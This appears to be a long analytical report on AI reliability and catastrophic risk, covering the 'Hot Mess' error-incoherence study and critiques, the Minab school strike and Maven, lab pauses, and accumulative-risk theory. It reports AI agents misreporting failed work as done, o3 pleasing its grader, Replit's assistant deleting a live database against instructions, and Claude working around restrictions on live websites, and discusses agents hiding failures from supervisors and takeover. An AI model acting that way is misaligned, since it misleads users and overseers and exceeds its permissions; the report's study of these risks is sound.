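Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded 20 times in a row on almost half of the tasks and about 36 percent of the time on the rest. If it had had the same 66.5 percent chance on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 3 tasks in 10,000. A company that knew which tasks the model did reliably could use it for those and keep people on the others.

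But the company might not notice when the model failed. Many unsuccessful runs ended normally after the agent had changed some records. Sometimes the agent carried on as if a failed action had worked, or told the customer that everything was done after updating the wrong record. Epic's sepsis model and Michigan's fraud software caused harm because staff likewise had no easy way to tell a wrong output from a right one.

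Newer models aren't always better at this work. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3 percent, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69 percent of attempts at retail tasks but only 8 percent of attempts at car insurance tasks. An insurer that had seen only the retail results could easily deploy it far beyond its competence.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system can repeat the same mistake or make a different one each time. Which pattern is more common matters for existential risk, because a system with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while a muddled one should fail in many.

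Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance. The team did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from one run to the next. The researchers calculated the share of the error that came from variance and called it "error-incoherence".

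Here is an invented example that uses the calculation they applied to software tests. Two models each attempt ten tasks ten times, which makes 100 runs, and each fails 20 of them. The first fails the same two tasks every time, always by deleting the same file. The second fails every task twice, in various ways. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0 gives:

| | Failed runs | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
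|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two tasks every time | 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Every task, twice each | 20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The two models would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test, but they need different remedies. Running the second model several times and taking the most common result would probably fix most of its mistakes, whereas rerunning the first would only delete the file again. A tester would find the first model's fault quickly, though, and could stop using it for those two tasks.

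Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. They used difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and a questionnaire on topics such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question so that they could measure consistency.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This could be because models think longer about hard questions and give more varied answers to them. To check, the researchers compared a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

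Model size had no such clear effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors seemed slightly less consistent, but the researchers call this trend noisy.

They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at moving towards it consistently.

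Averaging several answers made o4-mini's errors more consistent, as the theory predicts. Companies can use this method when a model answers questions, but it is much less practical for agents, because an action such as sending an email can't be repeated many times and averaged.

### Industrial accidents or wrong goals?

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If they are right, many of the harms described so far are a better guide to the future than stories about scheming machines. Uber's car, for example, hit Elaine Herzberg after its software repeatedly changed how it classified her.

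This would not make advanced AI safe. A system that lost track of its task while running a reactor could kill many people, although fields like nuclear power have so far been slow to give AI control. But such an accident would usually be local, and people could respond to it without an intelligent opponent working against them.

Several critics pointed out that the forecast goes well beyond the evidence. The measure gives the share of the error that is inconsistent, not the amount of error. Suppose an old model fails 100 times in 1,000 runs, and half of the failures are inconsistent. A new model fails ten times in 1,000 runs, and nine of the failures are inconsistent. The inconsistent share has risen from 50 to 90 percent, but the number of inconsistent failures has fallen from 50 to nine, so it would be strange to call the new model more of a mess.

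*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection with an even smaller error and adds that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The team then revised the paper to use the narrower term "error-incoherence".

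The main finding, about longer reasoning, is more solid but could have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different fixes.

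Bias isn't the same as misalignment either. A weak model may give the same wrong answer to a science question every time because it learned a false fact, which isn't evidence about its goals. The small models that imitated a step-by-step program had high bias because they were bad at the task. So if bias falls as models grow, that may only be because they have learned more.

The models are also old, since the research took place in the summer of 2025, before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index. A year later, Li and colleagues tested models on business tasks, and Claude Opus 5 had the best average and a much better record over 20 runs than Kimi-K3. This is weak evidence that a strong model can be fairly consistent over many steps. But Li and colleagues didn't separate bias from variance, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

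### One consistent failure

Even if most failures of advanced AI are inconsistent, the few consistent ones could matter most. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and each makes its own random mistakes, some will lose files and others will send the wrong invoice, but the mistakes won't all lead to the same outcome. But if all the copies share a habit, such as hiding evidence of failure from their supervisors, they will do it wherever it is useful, even though it might account for only a tiny share of their errors.

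Hägele and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They divide bias into a model's failure to pursue its training objective and the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. They expect the first part and the variance to shrink as models improve. Any mistake in the training objective would then account for most of the remaining error. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen objectives. The tendency of later versions of o3 to please their grader is a possible example.

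They could also measure bias only where they knew the right answer in advance, as with multiple-choice questions and software tests. Nobody has an answer key for a model's long-term goals. The study shows that most of the errors it could measure on long tasks did not look like the result of a consistent hidden goal, but it can't show that models lack such goals.

A dangerous system also doesn't have to be single-minded. Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey in which separate groups of people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous humans, institutions and AI models, by intelligence and by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence about AI, since only 11 people did the ranking, and it is hardly reassuring. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that an orca would be much safer living next to a worm than next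 to a human, even though the worm may be more coherent.

### How much protection does unreliability give?

Unreliability protects people best when a harmful plan has to work the first time. If a system tried to take over and made an obvious blunder halfway through, people might notice and shut it down. If one mistake were enough to ruin a plan with 100 steps, a system that got each step right 99 percent of the time would still fail about 63 percent of the time. The sceptics have a point here, as long as agents make frequent mistakes and people respond to what they see.

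Unreliability protects people much less when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a company's computers, and the attacker loses almost nothing by failing. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99 percent. A criminal doesn't need a reliable agent for this, just as Alpöge didn't need Claude to be right every time. So the risk from misuse may grow with what a system can do on its best attempt, while the risk of a takeover depends more on what it can do reliably.

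People also deploy agents before they are reliable. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. They argue that the more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be. Someone who checks each suggestion can work with an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, but the same agent may be unacceptable if its decisions take effect without review.

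The protection is unlikely to be permanent, because developers are trying hard to remove it. Customers want agents that can finish long jobs without supervision, and as the LessWrong post points out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are putting great effort into building them. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues measured suggests that building such agents may take longer than the headlines imply, but it gives no reason to think the companies will fail.

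Greater reliability would prevent many of the harms AI causes now. But Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. If developers cut such an agent's error rate from 1 percent per step to 0.1 percent, it would complete 90 percent of its 100-step plans instead of 37 percent, including plans its user didn't want.

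## Are institutions more careful when the stakes are higher?

Institutions are usually more careful when a mistake would hurt them badly or when an outsider can stop them, but high stakes for other people often aren't enough. A company that wants to sell a new medical device in the US, for example, has to satisfy a regulator. In February 2026 American missiles apparently hit an Iranian school because officers relied on information that was about ten years old.

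People who accept the record of false fraud findings and wrongful arrests can still expect organisations to handle dangerous AI well only if they believe that organisations will take more care when more is at stake.

### The case for expecting caution

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in 2025. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which may transform society but will take decades and will stay under human control. A laboratory can invent a new method quickly, but someone then has to turn it into a product, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

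Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, such as predicting who will commit another crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these systems used regression, an old statistical method, with a small set of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the design behind ChatGPT.

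One proposed explanation is that people find it harder to predict how a complex model will fail, so safety concerns make them slower to use one. Regulation adds to the delay. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

Driverless cars are one example of developers taking more care when the stakes are higher. The program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human, by playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't let a car learn by crashing and could expand road testing only a little at a time. Waymo's low injury rate suggests the wait was worthwhile.

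If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have the most time to find faults in the most dangerous uses of AI, because adoption in those uses will stay slow. They also want regulators to step in as new dangerous uses appear.

### Simple systems and careless owners

The list of 50 applications shows which methods organisations use, but not how well anyone tested them. An agency might choose regression because it is cheap, because its staff understand it, or because it bought the software 15 years ago. Organisations that are slow to adopt new methods can still be careless with old ones. Robodebt used a method far older than regression, and the Australian government applied it to hundreds of thousands of people against legal advice. Idaho didn't check how many disabled people its budget formula was underfunding.

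Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis model to illustrate how hard it is to check a complex system. But hundreds of hospitals installed it, so it is also an example of a safety-critical field adopting a system before it had been thoroughly checked.

They acknowledge some careless launches, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose developers apparently hadn't expected long conversations. They add that these applications were fortunately not very consequential. That is true of a rude chatbot, but a false fraud finding can do serious harm, and the agency that makes it bears little of that harm.

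In later work with Rabanser and colleagues, Kapoor measured slow progress in the reliability of AI agents. This partly supports the original case, because it gives a sensible buyer a reason to wait. But they also described buyers who hadn't waited, such as New York City with its chatbot.

War is a harder test of the theory. Everyone involved knows that a mistake can kill people, but no outside regulator has to approve the software.

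### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just told families that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in conflicts, cites a Red Crescent doctor who said that staff moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the next missile hit that room.

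Early death counts were too high. In March Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and in April the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) gave at least 175 in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. By then the local prosecutor had lowered Iran's own figure from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Many of the bodies were so badly damaged that the authorities needed DNA tests to identify them, which may explain some of the confusion.

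Airwars has since identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations mission also counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys, though many reports called it a girls' school.

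The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump blamed Iran. But munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which no other country in the war is known to have. A preliminary American assessment also found the US at fault. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which fought the war, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American strike.

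### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by about 2016, coloured walls by 2018, and playground markings later. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils. But according to a New York Times report that Airwars cites, Central Command officers set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

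At least one person in the US military had noticed the change years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how an analyst's note about the change at the site went unread and never reached the people choosing targets, because the military's systems didn't exchange information.

Former military officers told the news site Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame (Albergotti 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The article explains that the base was a fixed target, probably from a list that the military had built over decades and that its lawyers had reviewed. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Staff would have checked the list again in the day or two before the attack, but they had little reason to doubt it without comparing new satellite images with old ones.

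Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be right about what AI could have done, but the US military was using an AI system that day, and it didn't prevent the strike.

### What Maven did

That system was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It can suggest targets and which units and weapons should attack them, according to Albergotti and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

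The evidence against Maven is weaker than some headlines imply. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the summary, the officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

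According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, the recommendation may only have repeated the database's mistake of describing the site as a military base. David Petraeus, a retired American general who wasn't part of the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Nobody has shown that Maven mistook a school for a base, but it may still have made the strike more likely. Staff who had to approve so many targets so quickly had less time to look for outdated intelligence, and some may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. Unless someone had shown that Maven could catch outdated intelligence, relying on it to do so would count as using it beyond its competence, even if every part of the software worked as designed.

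Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence. Suppose one entry in 500 on a target list describes a building that civilians have since taken over. A military that attacks 20 targets a day would take 25 days on average to reach such a building, and someone may notice the error in that time. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit about two such buildings on the first day.

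In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are out of date and don't explain Minab, where the problem was an old record, not a blurred image. But if they were accurate, the Pentagon was already expanding a system that was worse than human analysts at identifying objects, a basic part of the job.

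### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff. According to Erfan's summary, it cut about 90 percent of them, leaving fewer than 20 in the whole department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

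A larger team might not have saved the school, since ten people couldn't have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day. But they could have started with places where civilians were likely to be, and a recent satellite image of the school would have shown them a playground.

Crootof blames the Pentagon and places Minab in a series of preventable mistakes. American strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Such mistakes can happen without Maven, but Maven may still have contributed to the one at Minab, just as Uber's software can be at fault for a death even though human drivers also kill pedestrians.

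On current evidence, old, human-produced data was the main cause, reduced review made the error harder to catch, and AI probably contributed mostly through speed and misplaced trust in it. The full Pentagon report could change this assessment.

### What the Pentagon did next

In response to the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an analyst's note could get lost again.

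The Pentagon has been much slower to explain what happened. The Associated Press (2026) found no final public account after more than 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Cooper told Congress in May that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents described in a newspaper article and had concluded that only Minab matched an American strike, but a weekend is a very short time to rule out the other 38.

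Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven. In March, the month after the strike, it made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). By September more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon committed to Maven before it had finished finding out what had gone wrong, although an organisation can reasonably improve a tool while expanding its use.

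Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, so the military took nine years to reach this point. Adoption was slow at first, but the careful checking that was supposed to come with slow adoption didn't happen. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The number of targets hit is a proxy for winning a war, and it is much easier to measure.

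The high stakes also created pressure to be less careful as well as more careful. Fear of losing can make a military less careful with other people's lives. A commander who attacks too slowly may lose soldiers, while most of the harm from a wrong target falls on people in another country who can't vote, sue or take their business elsewhere.

### A supplier that refused

One AI company did argue that its product wasn't ready for the most dangerous use. In February 2026, shortly before the war, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough" for such weapons. He didn't rule them out forever, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

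The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in either way, but it insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that elected governments and the law, not a private supplier, should set limits on the military. This principle is reasonable, but it offers little protection when the law doesn't specify how reliable a weapon has to be.

When Anthropic didn't give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation during the case. These rulings were about whether the government could punish the company in this way, not whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon.

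The refusal is evidence that a company will sometimes give up business because its product isn't good enough. But it also shows how expensive refusing can be, and a customer as large as the Pentagon can look for a more willing supplier. In terms of the incentive model described earlier, the government raised the cost of holding back.

Anthropic's limit also wouldn't have protected the school in Minab, because humans were still approving the targets. Claude was already part of Maven, where, according to Albergotti, it scanned and summarised documents. A rule that requires a human decision is much weaker if the human has only a minute to decide and is looking at old information. Albergotti reports that neither the military nor Palantir had shown any wish to remove people from targeting altogether, and the more immediate worry was whether people could keep up.

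### When the laboratories stop

The companies that build the most capable models say AI could be catastrophic, so if higher stakes make organisations careful, these companies should be especially careful. They have recently stopped some work at their own expense.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are serious measures, but the attack on Hugging Face in July was already a clear warning that the company's containment could fail.

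On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A delay without an incident is better evidence of foresight than a pause after a failure, but its effect may be small, since smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

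In February, Anthropic had moved in the other direction by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, as critics pointed out in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. A company that delays voluntarily can choose a time when delay does it little harm, so a commitment matters most when stopping would hurt the company, for instance because a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic could argue that stopping alone does little good if less careful companies carry on, and this may be true. But every company in the race can make the same argument, so none of them stops.

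Anthropic also had trouble controlling its existing models. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report this.

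The police had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. It published the incidents and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a better response than Australia's to the warnings about Robodebt. However, expertise and sincere concern evidently don't remove the problem, since Anthropic's staff know more about the dangers than almost any welfare agency or hospital would, and the company had still allowed models to act on live websites without a dependable way of noticing when they did something wrong.

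The laboratories' record on caution is therefore mixed. They do stop, but they mostly decide for themselves when and for how long. An airline, by contrast, normally can't decide for itself that a new type of aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers.

### What experts expect from competition

Many AI experts regard competition as one of the most serious risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

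The experts first assumed that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks. One risk they assessed was competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent). Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous capabilities, which they gave a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm.

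Lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to most of the failures in hospitals and on the road, wasn't among the five most severe risks. For a future with practical safety measures, the experts put all 24 risks above 5 percent but only five above 10 percent. Neither lack of capability nor competition was among those five, which puts each between 5 and 10 percent. For competition, that is down from 16.6 percent, so the experts apparently thought that people could do a good deal to contain it.

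A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy, so an event can qualify while falling far short of extinction. An expert who expected an expensive market crash and one who expected a deadly pandemic could give the same answer. The percentages are also averages of personal judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes.

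The experts held AI developers, governments and regulators most responsible for dealing with the risks, but judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, which is the same problem as in the earlier model of incentives. The experts also ranked national security among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance.

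## Can present harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe if they also damaged people's ability to recover, but most of the harms on record don't seem to have done that. Some researchers think a catastrophe doesn't have to begin with a superintelligent system, because many smaller failures could weaken a society until it couldn't survive a shock it would once have recovered from. This goes further than the common-cause argument, in which present harms are symptoms of deeper problems, because here the harms help to cause the catastrophe.

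### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive". In it, an extremely capable system causes one event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A famous example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that uses up the whole world, including the people, to make as many paperclips as possible.

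In "accumulative" risk, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This could happen without any single AI system being superintelligent. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power and phone networks, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs. People censor themselves because they assume the government is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

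Then the collapse begins:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts cut off essential services, and financial markets crash.
3. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Faults in the AI systems used in healthcare and communications get worse under the strain, so these services start failing too.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
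6. Civilisation collapses, possibly for good.

Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. It shows how harms in different sectors could make one another worse, but its trigger, power outages on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier damage matters. The story also doesn't explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild, and the collapse would be existential only if they couldn't.

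### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which is that these systems could be a risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity might easily survive the war, but the fighting could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

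Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes from existing kinds of AI to larger dangers:

| What AI affects | What could happen | Danger that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between countries | An AI arms race and cyberattacks raise tensions | Nuclear war, biological weapons |
| Safety work | Competing developers cut corners | Advanced AI with the wrong goals |
| What people believe | Social media feeds spread false information | Pandemics, climate change |
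| Biological research | Malicious users design new germs | Engineered pandemics |
| Energy use | Training large models emits carbon dioxide | Climate change |
| Government surveillance | Rulers can watch everyone | Permanent dictatorship |
| Corporate power | Lobbying makes political decisions worse | All of them |

They expect AI to have little effect on natural dangers such as asteroids, except that a distracted or divided world would respond less well. They think relations between countries probably matter most, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they call this conclusion highly uncertain. They mostly leave out AI's benefits, such as its possible use in responding to disasters, so their map can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

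The routes also differ greatly in strength. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year, so that was less than a hundred-millionth of the total. Newer models use far more energy, but an arrow on a diagram doesn't show how large the effect is. The route through social media is also uncertain, because researchers still dispute how much harm ranked feeds do.

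Even a weak risk factor can matter when an existential catastrophe is possible. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that permanently ruins civilisation is 1 percent this century, and an AI arms race raises it to 1.1 percent. That extra 1 in 1,000 chance would be worth a lot of effort to prevent, but nobody could detect a change that small in the historical record.

Hardly any of these routes begin with the kind of mistake that led to false fraud findings or missed cases of sepsis. The danger from surveillance, for example, comes partly from software that works. Face-matching errors can put an innocent person in jail, but high accuracy would make the software more useful to a dictator.

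### Normal accidents

In 1979, technical faults and human errors caused a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied it and concluded that accidents like this are "normal" in some systems, meaning they are almost certain to happen eventually.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) explains that Perrow thought the danger was greatest in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled one, a failure in one part can quickly cause failures in others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over if a professor falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

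Suppose a plant has four safeguards, and each is down one day in 100. If they fail independently, all four will be down on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if a single power cut can disable all four, the risk may be thousands of times higher. In a complex system, the designers may not know that the safeguards share a weakness. Ordinary faults can also combine, as when an unread note, an old database and a missed check contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

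Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI models were already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems linked several models together. This is changing as companies give AI agents access to other software and let them work in teams. One remedy is to loosen the coupling again. For example, a car with a language model might require the driver to confirm an instruction before the car acts on it, though this would help only if drivers read the request before confirming.

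### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-mini depends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's software aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

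The software used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raises volume without adding buyers. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If such trading lifts volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a seller following the 9 percent rule goes from selling 900 a minute to selling 3,600.

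Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes how the buyers of E-mini futures disappeared. He worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. That morning there had been offers to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts. By 2:45 p.m. there were offers for about 1,000, and the price had fallen 5 percent in five minutes. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

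At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The E-mini's price soon began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' own automatic pauses took effect at different times, and some firms stopped trading because they couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell 36 percent in a few minutes, and some other shares sold for a penny or less. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

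The crash fits Perrow's theory well, because much of the software did roughly what its owners had designed it to do. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders they studied didn't change how they usually traded when prices fell. These traders and other short-term dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The selling software followed a simple rule and wasn't AI in any useful sense, so the crash is evidence about linked automatic systems, not about machine learning.

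Regulators responded by pausing trading in any large company's shares when the price moved 10 percent within five minutes, and later limited how far prices could move. On August 24, 2015, as fear about China's economy spread, automatic safeguards halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that the pauses affected 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments traded like shares. According to FA Magazine, SEC staff concluded that one exchange's price limits had made things worse by slowing the recovery after each halt.

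So a safeguard can become one more part that interacts badly with the others, as Perrow would expect. But the exchange then proposed wider limits, and trading continued. The two episodes are good evidence that small faults can combine into a big accident, but poor evidence that the accident would be permanent. In 2010, a pause of only five seconds helped reverse the E-mini's fall. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires failures to spread from markets to power grids, hospitals and armies faster than people can stop them.

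### Which harms pile up?

Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose AI does a fixed amount of new damage to a society each year, and people repair a fixed share of the existing damage. In the long run:

total damage = new damage per year / share repaired per year

If AI does 10 units of new damage a year and society repairs 20 percent of the accumulated damage each year, the total levels off at 50 units. If the share repaired then drops to 5 percent, the total climbs towards 200, even though AI does no more new damage each year than before. A society that would collapse at 100 units would reach that point about eight years after the drop. The units are invented, and nobody could measure them, but the example shows why the most dangerous harms may be those that make other harms harder to repair.

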